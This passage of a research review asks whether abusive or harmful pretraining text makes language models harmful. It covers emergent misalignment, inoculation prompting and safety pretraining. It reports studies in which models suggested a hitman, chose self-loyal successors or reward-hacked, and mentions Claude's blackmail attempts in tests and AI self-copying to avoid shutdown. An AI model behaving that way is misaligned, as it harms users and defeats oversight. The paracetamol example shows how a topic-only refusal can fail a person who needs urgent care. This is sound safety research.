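One objection to leaving abuse in the pretraining corpus is that the model will learn to be abusive. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text convincingly, which for an abusive thread means writing more abuse. The objection is at least partly right about base models: without steering, Li, Chen and colleagues' models wrote more toxic text if their training data included 4chan posts. But a base model can imitate a nurse as well as a bully, and fine-tuning is supposed to make it answer like the nurse. It is harder to establish whether the abuse still affects the model's behavior after fine-tuning.

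### Demonstrations and descriptions

Suppose a model reads these two sentences in pretraining:

- "Tell the council about the mold and I'll tell immigration about your cousin."
- "My landlord said that if I told the council about the mold, he'd tell immigration about my cousin."

A written threat is a demonstration of wrongdoing, because writing it makes the threat. The recipient's account of it is a description, even though it contains the same facts and most of the same words. Learning to predict the threat gives a model practice in threatening people, while learning to predict the account gives it practice in reporting a threat.

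This distinction is close to the one Mendu and colleagues draw between Toxic and Topical pages, but the two can give different results for the same text. An article praising an arson attack promotes harm, although it only describes the arson. A novel that plainly condemns its villain may still contain his threats word for word.

The effect of harmful text also depends on who seems to be speaking. In pretraining, the landlord's threat comes from a stranger on a web page. If fine-tuning presented the same sentence as the assistant's own reply to a tenant, it would make the assistant more likely to threaten its users. The most alarming experiments used examples in which the assistant was the speaker, so they are weak evidence about what a model learns from strangers' words.

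### What insecure code taught GPT-4o

The best known of these experiments dates from February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extended it a year later in the journal Nature. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

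The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new programming tasks, as the researchers expected. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Misaligned here means harmful or hostile in ways the developers never intended. For example, the model suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this spread from a narrow task to general misconduct "emergent misalignment."

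In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example for teaching. The model trained on this version did not become similarly misaligned. The assistant sabotages a trusting user in the original data, whereas in the control it does what the user asked. The researchers therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters, as well as the content of what it writes. If so, a filter that checked only the code could not tell the damaging dataset from the safe one.

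Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusal. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but showed no similar hostility in response to other prompts. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent ones.

One explanation for why fine-tuning on bad code leads a model to give advice about hitmen is that the model learned about malicious characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning makes the assistant behave more like one of them. Becoming malicious in general may also be easier than learning a single bad habit. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. On this account, reading about villains in pretraining does not by itself make the model behave harmfully, but later training can draw on what the model learned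 about them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a new character. They found that the closer a question was to the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal representation, the more often the fine-tuned model gave evil answers. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Betley and colleagues likewise got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted as Python code. If resemblance to the training data explains most of the effect, a model trained on abuse from web forums should reproduce it mainly in conversations that look like web forums.

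### Text about AI systems

Pretraining itself can change how a model acts, at least when the text concerns AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent nonhumans. This removed 9.3 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the total and included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

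The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

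| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50 percent, so the model trained on extra stories of misconduct performed at about chance. On the new situations, it did no worse than the model trained on ordinary text. The drop from removing discussion of AI is better evidence that such text does harm. Still, adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered the harmful option before rejecting it, so the best-behaved model had been trained on a lot of text about misconduct.

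All four models then received the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of misconduct now did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behavior easier to train away, as Li, Chen and colleagues' theory would predict. But they trained only one model of each kind, and when they added the stories late in pretraining, some of the increase in misalignment remained after the further training.

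The stories seem to work a little like demonstrations. A news report about an AI that copies itself to avoid shutdown tells a human reader what happened, but for a model that will later read "You are an AI assistant", it is also an example of how AI assistants act. A racist forum post contains no AI assistant, so it is risky to apply these percentages to ordinary abusive text.

Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for Claude's attempts at blackmail in tests. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as believing that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Anthropic also attributes the behavior largely to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat without tool use. The company thinks Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it could act on its own in unfamiliar situations. If so, the contents of the pretraining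 corpus would matter most in situations that safety training did not cover.

### Inoculation prompting

The control with the teacher suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, which two teams developed separately in 2025. Developers add an instruction requesting the bad behavior to the training data, then leave it out when people use the model.

In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to math problems, written in capital letters. Ordinarily the model picks up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. Because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, training did less to change its usual language.

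They applied the same method to emergent misalignment, training models on insecure code, examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) or answers expressing eccentric tastes. The tastes were harmless, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on them still made the model misaligned. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow habits, including writing insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect on misalignment.

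Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch the mechanism in a formula:

change in the behavior = k × (T* − Tₛ)

Here T* is how strongly the training data show the behavior, and Tₛ is how strongly the untrained model shows it when given the instruction. The factor k is how much of the change carries over once the instruction is gone. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

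Their experiment with toxic text shows how this might work. They collected 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people argue with each other's opinions, and selected for replies that were both persuasive and toxic. The replies averaged 0.362 on a harassment scale from 0 to 1. If a model scored 0.02 before fine-tuning and 0.30 when told to be mean, then with k equal to 1, plain fine-tuning would raise its score by 0.342, and fine-tuning with the instruction by only 0.062.

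In the experiment, four of the five instructions the researchers tried, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post", produced a less harassing model than plain fine-tuning followed by a request to be nice. The fifth, an instruction to write something that would trigger a moderation system, failed, perhaps because it didn't tell the model clearly enough what to write. More strongly worded instructions worked better. People wrote the training replies on an ordinary forum, so this experiment is more relevant to abuse on the web than experiments with insecure code are, although fine-tuning still presented the replies as the assistant's own words.

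In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request, and early results suggested that its effect weakens with longer training. Tan and colleagues could still get misaligned answers from inoculated models with a simple instruction about writing code. Still, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that inoculated reward hackers scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. It also reports that training models instead on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior got them to express that belief, even in debate, but did not prevent the misalignment.

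Web pages may also provide some inoculation. When a model reaches the tenth insult in a thread, it can already expect it from the forum's name and the first nine insults. By the reasoning behind the formula, the tenth insult should then do little to change how the model writes elsewhere. This extrapolates from fine-tuning to pretraining, but it would help explain how models can read billions of tokens of abuse and still answer politely.

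### Ordinary toxic text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing ordinary web text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified patterns of internal activity that drive emergent misalignment in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its answers misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that activated the patterns most. They found fandom pages about fictional villains, mocking opinion pieces and stories of domination, but also first-person accounts of abuse, so a filter built on these patterns could also remove victims' testimony.

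They then fine-tuned models on the documents, presenting each one as an assistant's reply. The human-written text never produced misalignment without also making the model incoherent. In the worst case, 4.58 percent of answers were misaligned and 32.08 percent were incoherent. They also had another model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on these produced up to 10.42 percent misaligned answers, with fewer than 10 percent incoherent. Fine-tuning it on synthetic answers based on random documents produced 3.96 percent misaligned answers, so the dark subject matter was part of the cause.

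This result is encouraging for defenders of exposure, but the support it offers is weaker than it appears. The study did not count incoherent answers as misaligned, so it may have missed some harm. Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models already trained as assistants, using at most 1,000 of these cleaned-up documents, and lacked the resources to add or remove such text during pretraining.

Two other results are less reassuring. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) describes models that developed "dark personality traits" after further pretraining on junk Twitter posts, which were low-effort and attracted a lot of attention but were not necessarily abusive. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an experiment posted on a forum, found that fine-tuning on swearing also produced a misaligned model, though with a different character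 from the one that insecure code produces. Training an assistant to swear can therefore affect more than its word choice.

Harmful text can also make a model behave less harmfully if it comes with critiques. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) finished pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning, both versions refused harmful requests about equally often. Further training on general preferences then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version. Essays and other material about how AI should behave gave little or no such protection. However, Lu and colleagues did not test the critiques without the unsafe drafts, so the drafts may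 have contributed nothing.

The proportion of bad examples also matters. Betley and colleagues cite an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which the model became misaligned only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. Toxic pages make up a far smaller share of the web corpora that Mendu and colleagues examined, so those corpora would seem to fall well below that threshold.

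But dilution can hide a problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that included a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish and in no other dish. Even when 10 to 30 percent of the recipes were poisonous, the models gave misaligned answers to questions that contained cues from the harmful recipes. A developer who leaves abusive text in the corpus should therefore test the finished assistant both with polite questions and in conversations that resemble the forums the text came from.

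## Teaching about harm with rewritten text, warning tags and moral lessons

A developer who finds an abusive page in the corpus can delete it, leave it unchanged, mark it with a warning, or have another model rewrite it to explain the abuse. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried the last two in *Safety Pretraining*. They also pretrained a model on safe text alone, and it complied with more harmful requests than a model trained on unfiltered web text. They attributed this to a lack of exposure to harmful text, but their other results suggest a different explanation.

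### From a web page to a lesson

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then trained a classifier on those scores. They scored the rest of the corpus with both the classifier and an open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and kept the higher of the two scores.

| Score | Examples from the scoring instructions | What the researchers did with the page |
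|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept it |
| 1 | "Damn", casual mentions of alcohol | Rewrote it |
| 2 | Minor insults, amateur financial advice, brief mentions of politics or religion | Rewrote it |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of self-harm | Rewrote it |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal activities | Turned it into a refusal |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts | Turned it into a refusal |

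The scale measures how unsuitable a page is for a general audience, which is not quite the same as how much harm it does. A sober news report that mentions a suicide could score 3. The researchers also kept the higher score so that they would miss fewer harmful pages, which meant flagging some harmless ones. Some models that they tried and rejected were much worse about flagging harmless pages. One gave an article about motorized sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", and another flagged a page of Christmas worksheets for possible illegal activity.

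Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. The researchers first asked for a high-level summary, but this left out too much. They later told the model to keep every idea, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context. The format varied at random, so a page could become a podcast for middle school students, a textbook chapter or a chat between friends. The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens of new text.

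One of the original pages, from an online image collection, has a caption describing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. Two of the Black victims are still hanging and a third is on the ground. According to the caption, postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest of the page is mostly an empty comment section and an invitation to register.

In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent what is happening in the picture. The parent says it is a reminder of a time when some people did very hurtful things to others, and explains what lynchings were. When the child asks why anyone would do that, the parent talks about racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

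Unlike the caption, the conversation condemns the killings and gives a cause. But the part that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the date, the city, the number of victims and the souvenirs, though some of these may come up later in the conversation. The souvenirs may be the most instructive detail on the page, because they show how many ordinary people approved. The child mentions trees, which are not in the caption.

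The original caption reports a lynching without promoting one, so it is not abusive, and Mendu and colleagues would probably call it Topical. Rewriting made its terse description of harm gentler and more explicit.

For pages that scored 4 or 5, a model wrote a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful based on the page. The assistant politely declines, explains the problem and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or roles such as "student" and "teacher". Llama then turned the dialogues into articles in the style of educational websites. The researchers call these articles moral education. For example, a page of racist jokes might lead to a dialogue in which the assistant refuses to provide more of them, and then to an article on why such jokes hurt people. The researchers pretrained the model on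 these dialogues and articles alongside ordinary web pages.

### Warning tags

The last ingredient, a warning tag, developed from conditional pretraining, the method RogerDearnaley had recommended to MiguelDev. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, had a classifier score every sentence in their corpus for toxicity and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to estimate

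P(next sentence | earlier text),

the probability of a sentence given what came before. With the markers, the model instead learns

P(next sentence | marker, earlier text).

The model still learns from toxic sentences, but it learns that they follow the "bad" marker. When people use the model, the developer supplies the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that usually follows it.

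Korbak and colleagues tested this on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity of the models' text, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. Filtering out the most toxic documents gave the second-lowest average. The researchers also tried to keep models from revealing personal information and to get them to write tidy code. On those two tasks, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method they tried.

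Adding the markers late was less effective. Korbak and colleagues pretrained some models without markers for half of the training data and then with them for a further 1.6 billion tokens, but these models never caught up with those that had markers from the start. Even the best models gave increasingly offensive replies when another model spent ten rounds looking for prompts that would provoke them, and the trend showed no sign of leveling off.

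Earlier researchers had put similar markers at the start of whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that marking individual sentences worked much better. They also mention that markers worked well against toxicity in Google's PaLM 2, a far larger model, though only a fraction of its pretraining data had them.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as Korbak and colleagues' models had, but well short of the 7 billion that MiguelDev had asked for on LessWrong. They inserted a single tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" only into passages that scored as unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5 percent of each passage's length. The tagged models therefore seem to have been trained on some raw harmful text, but with frequent warnings.

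Korbak and colleagues' marker tells the model in advance what kind of text to write. Maini and colleagues' tag works more like a smoke alarm, because what matters is

P(tag | text so far),

the probability that the tag would come next. Their method for using it, Safe Beam Search, keeps several possible versions of an answer in progress at once. At each step, the program extends every version by a token and checks how likely the tag is to follow. It throws away the half with the highest probabilities, then keeps the versions that the model considers most likely among the rest. If an answer begins to drift toward instructions for a scam, the tag should become more likely and the program should drop that version.

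### What each ingredient added

After pretraining, every model went through the same fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and examples of refusal. Both the standard model and the model with the full set of safety ingredients then refused almost every harmful request. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. This training is unrelated to safety, but it can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rates below therefore measure how well the refusals lasted.

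| Pretraining text | Attack success after math fine-tuning | Average score on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | – |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Warning tags and Safe Beam Search added | 8.4% | – |

Moral education lowered attack success by 5.1 percentage points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the rewritten pages (10.2), although Maini and colleagues say it brought the largest gain. It was added last, when there was less left to gain, but its relative reduction was also the smallest. The refusal dialogues probably helped because they gave the model early practice at what the test required.

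The researchers also suggest that moral education helps a model understand why a request is unsafe. That may be true, but counting refusals cannot establish it, because a model can refuse a request without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Later attempts to teach values through documents have had mixed results. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the effects persisted through further training in some experiments but were weaker in others, where models had to resist active pressure.

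The fall from 20.0 to 8.4 percent combines the effects of two changes, the tags and Safe Beam Search, the new way of choosing answers. To show that tags belong in pretraining, Maini and colleagues compared their tagged model, at about 8 percent, with one trained on the tag only during fine-tuning, at about 30 percent. But the second model had an ordinary pretraining corpus, so it may also have lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which could explain some of the gap. Anyone who downloads the model can also leave out Safe Beam Search, a weakness that Xu and colleagues saw in separate safety classifiers.

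In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the model that Maini and colleagues had released. Math fine-tuning raised its attack success rate from 0.16 to 0.80 percent, while the rate for a standard model of the same size rose from 2.58 to 14.16 percent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples did more damage to both models. The released model's name on its download page, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but no tags, so the comparable figure from the original experiment is probably 20.0 percent. The exact percentages evidently depend heavily on how researchers fine-tune and test the models, but both groups found a large advantage for the safety-pretrained model.

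Shang and colleagues also found that the safety-pretrained model was much less capable, averaging 27.4 percent on four general tests against 48.0 percent for the standard model. The gap probably comes from something other than the safety text, because Maini and colleagues' own model trained on unfiltered text scored only 27.4 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Shang and colleagues' standard model scored 49.6 percent. The two models Shang and colleagues compared must therefore differ in other ways, which might also affect how well refusals last.

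### Why the safe-only model did worse

Defenders of exposure can point to the rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent when Maini and colleagues kept only the safest pages. The researchers' explanation is that the model, "having never seen unsafe patterns, fails to learn how to respond to them." Taken literally, this is wrong. The safe-only model lacked unsafe text in pretraining, but every model's later fine-tuning included harmful requests and suitable refusals.

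Like earlier filters, this one also removed a lot of other text. It could remove a page for a mild swear word, a passing reference to religion or a brief mention of self-harm, and it would have removed the lynching postcard. The safe-only model may therefore have read too little discussion of abuse, rather than too little abusive text.

Losing those pages did not make the model less capable in general, since its average score on the general tests hardly changed. But those tests mostly cover science, common sense, trivia and arithmetic, so a model could do well on them after reading very little about quarrels, fraud or crime. A better control would remove the same number of harmless pages, as *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* did. A 5-point difference between two pretraining runs could also be partly due to chance.

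The model trained on safe pages plus rewritten ones had an attack success rate of 33.6 percent, 5.2 points lower than the model trained on the unfiltered web. Its refusals lasted better even though it was trained on much less raw harmful text. The explanations of harm in the rewritten pages seem to have supplied what the safe-only model lacked. This is evidence against the claim that raw harmful text is the best source of safe behavior, at least for a small model and this kind of test.

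Still, the rewritten pages differed from the originals in tone as well as in their treatment of harm. Llama 3.1 8B wrote them patiently, as if talking to children, and the new model may have picked up some caution from that tone. Maini and colleagues could have checked this by having Llama rewrite an equal number of harmless pages in the same styles. If those had helped as much, the explanations of harm would account for less of the improvement.

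The table also has no model trained on unfiltered text with all the lessons added, which would show whether raw harmful text contributes anything once explanations are available. Tice and colleagues ran a similar comparison with text about AI. When they added documents about well-behaved AI to both a corpus cleared of discussion of AI and an unfiltered one, the models trained on the cleared corpus were slightly less misaligned. Text about AI is very different from racist abuse, but the result doesn't suggest that the bad examples were needed.

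Model size matters too. None of Maini and colleagues' models reached 29 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25. A model that weak may need explicit explanations of what is wrong with a request, whereas a stronger one might infer this from safe text, as Wu predicted. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still learn suitable behavior on the topic the filter had removed.

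### Keeping the insult and rewriting the reply

If whole pages are rewritten so that every insult becomes a lesson about insults, the model may get little practice at continuing safely after a real one. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore rewrote only part of each document. They cut documents into pieces of 128 tokens and had another model write safe replacements for unsafe pieces, leaving the text before them unchanged. The model in training therefore learned to continue unsafe openings safely. Xu and colleagues had done much the same with chatbot conversations in 2020.

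The Meta researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on documents selected for unsafe content. On a set of safety tests that included toxic prompts, the model trained on the original text scored 85.2 out of 100, and the one trained on rewritten continuations scored 96.7. In a separate experiment, they continued training an already pretrained model on a cleaner corpus. Cleaner data alone did little at that stage, raising the model's safety score from 76.9 to 77.0.

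The safety scores of the models trained from scratch should be read with some caution, because these models wrote very badly. When a judge compared their continuations of ordinary text with those of the fully pretrained model, it preferred theirs less than 2 percent of the time. Yet even the model trained from scratch on the original unsafe text had a higher safety score than the fully pretrained model, 85.2 against 76.9. A model can score well on safety partly because its writing is too incoherent to offend anyone. But both models trained from scratch wrote about equally badly, so incoherence is less likely to explain the gap between them. The experiment did not include a model trained on fully rewritten documents, so it is unclear whether keeping the unsafe opening made any difference.

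### When to introduce the lessons

If a model can learn about harm from explanations, a developer still has to decide when to introduce them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Maini's, compared 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 600 billion tokens each. One model trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons from the beginning. Others trained on only safe text for the first 20 percent (120 billion tokens) or 60 percent (360 billion tokens) before this material was added, and another trained on only safe text throughout. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without warning tags.

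The best starting point depended on how the finished model chose its words:

| Test | Best start with ordinary decoding | Best start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning as an assistant | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on math | about 20% | 0% |
| Against automated jailbreaks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

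For the jailbreak test, a program spent 500 steps searching for a string of characters that, added to a harmful request, would make the model begin its answer with "Sure".

The abstract recommends introducing the lessons early, but starting at the very beginning was consistently best only with Safe Beam Search, and even then not against jailbreaks. With ordinary decoding, a model could train on 120 billion tokens of safe text first and do at least as well as one given the lessons from the start. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general facts before caution. Safe Beam Search depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which may take longer to learn.

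Sam and colleagues also trained probes to tell 500 safe pages from 500 unsafe ones using activity from the model's last layer. The probes worked best when the lessons had begun at the start of pretraining, especially with tags. But with ordinary decoding, models whose lessons began 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining were often safer, so representing harm more clearly does not guarantee that a model will behave more safely.

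The safe-only model was the least safe of the group straight after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier result. But it was the only one trained without refusals, rewritten pages or moral lessons, so the experiment cannot show whether it was less safe because it had not been exposed to harmful content or because it had not been taught about it.

The effect of timing is also hard to separate from the effect of quantity, because a model that starts the lessons 60 percent of the way through pretraining trains on far fewer of them than one that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues point out that more lessons did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity can't explain everything. A fairer test would give every model the same number of lessons and vary only the timing. That would be expensive, since each pretraining run used 32 Nvidia H100 chips for six or seven days.

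## Whether a model can refuse what it does not know

The filter behind Maini and colleagues' safe-only model removed unsuitable pages on every subject, whereas a developer worried about weapons science would remove only that subject. The model would then have to refuse questions about a subject it has learned little about, and Wu raised the concern in a blog post that it could not. In the most direct test so far, Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data of a series of models, then tried to teach the models to refuse medical questions.

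### Removing medicine word by word

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so filtering those abilities out would have made no visible difference. Medicine is also close to biology, which they wanted the models to keep, much as a developer removing weapons science would want to keep chemistry. They counted symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or childcare.

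Most filters keep or drop whole documents, which discards a lot of unrelated text when a subject is scattered. In the corpus of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, about 77 percent of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. They therefore built a second classifier that judged each token separately. It used the text on both sides of the token, because a word like "virus" can belong to virology or to computer security. In the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", a good token filter would flag "insert the catheter" and leave the rest.

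The researchers handled the flagged tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads "insert the catheter", but the training program skips the adjustment that would make it better at predicting those words. With removal, the program also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the words. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the medical words from the text that follows them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

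Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the lost ability as a slowdown:

slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered)

Here C(filtered) is the computation used to train a filtered model, and C(unfiltered) is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Computation in these experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, so the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of about 20 million parameters would. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

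The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine, and token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology. When the token-filtered models answered common health questions in their own words, another AI model rated their correctness 10 to 20 times lower. If a model has to understand a subject to refuse questions about it, these models should have failed to refuse medical questions.

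### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford first checked whether the models could still tell medical text from other text. They trained probes on about 2 million tokens and found that the filtered models were only slightly worse at this than the unfiltered ones. The gap was larger for small token-filtered models, but it closed as the models grew.

For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which they had already trained as chat assistants, on health questions that people often type into search engines, paired with one-sentence refusals, and general non-medical requests, paired with normal answers. A model that generalized correctly would refuse new health questions and answer everything else. In a second version of the test, the models had to produce a single special refusal marker instead of a sentence.

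| Filtering method | Refusing in a sentence, compared with the unfiltered model | Refusing with a marker, compared with the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refused about twice as many health questions, with no notable rise in other refusals | Refused substantially more health questions |
| Token masking | Refused slightly fewer health questions | About the same |
| Document filtering | Refused general requests almost as often as health questions | Refused slightly fewer health questions, and few general requests |

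Rathi and Radford conclude that token filtering makes a model easier to control on the missing subject. Their results support this for removing tokens, but masking them gave no advantage. The masked model is also a poor test of ignorance, since it had read all the medical words in the corpus without learning to predict them. The removal model is a better test, and it refused best of all the models.

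The doubled refusal rate probably overstates how much ignorance helps. Doubling means the unfiltered model can't have refused more than about half of the health questions, even though it knew far more medicine. Commercial assistants learn to refuse much more reliably than that, so the fine-tuning was probably light, and more of it might have closed the gap between the two models. The experiment does show that a model can be very ignorant of a subject and still learn to refuse questions about it.

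Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learns to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not, so it could detect medical text without understanding it. This would explain why removal beat masking, because the masked model was still exposed to the medical words. The explanation fits the document-filtered model less well. That model was exposed to medical words only in the pages its filter missed, so they should have been fairly unfamiliar, yet it did worse than the unfiltered model, to which they were familiar. Perhaps it had learned too little medicine to recognize the subject by its content but too much for the words to stand out. Its results also improved when it only had to produce a marker, so part of its trouble may have been with writing refusals rather than recognizing medicine.

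Teaching a model to refuse requests that contain unfamiliar terms would not work for toxicity. Every word in the threat "Saw your daughter leaving school today" also appears in harmless text, so a filtered model would find none of them strange. Rathi and Radford use this difference between toxicity and unfamiliar subject matter to reconcile their result with studies in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognizing it. The difference may also help explain why the refusals of Maini and colleagues' safe-only model were fragile. It may help explain a result in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) too, where the filtered model resisted jailbreaks less well than models that had read the harmful documents with short moral reflections added. A review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), makes a similar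 distinction, reporting that filtering seems to build durable safeguards for whole fields of science but not for toxicity.

### Three questions about a painkiller

Rathi and Radford used probes to test whether models trained on data with medical content filtered out could tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. The token-filtered models were substantially worse at this than the unfiltered model, although they could separate either kind of paper from non-medical text about as well. The document-filtered model did better than the token-filtered ones, presumably because it had learned some medicine from what its filter left in the data. All of these models had only 61 million parameters. The gap in recognizing medical text closed in larger models, so this gap might too, but nobody has checked.

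Telling neurology from infectious disease is also much easier than deciding which medical questions are dangerous. Suppose three people write to a chatbot about paracetamol, the painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen:

1. "How long should I wait between two doses of paracetamol?"
2. "I took twelve 500 mg paracetamol tablets yesterday for a toothache. I feel fine. Should I do anything?"
3. "How could I poison my uncle with paracetamol so that his doctor thinks he's just ill?"

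A model that recognizes only the topic will refuse all three. The first person is mildly annoyed and reads the packet, and the third gets the right response. For the second, who needs medical help immediately, a refusal could be disastrous. Twelve such tablets in a day are well over the usual maximum, and a person may feel fine at first while paracetamol damages their liver. Adding "please ask a doctor" improves the refusal, but the first person gets the same sentence, so it conveys no urgency.

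*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a five-point scale that researchers use to grade how harmful a medical chatbot's responses are. One fault on the scale is failing to recommend professional or emergency care when the patient needs it, and the best score goes to a refusal that also directs the patient to safe or professional help. A model without medical knowledge could learn to add such a recommendation to every refusal, but it could not tell which patients need emergency care.

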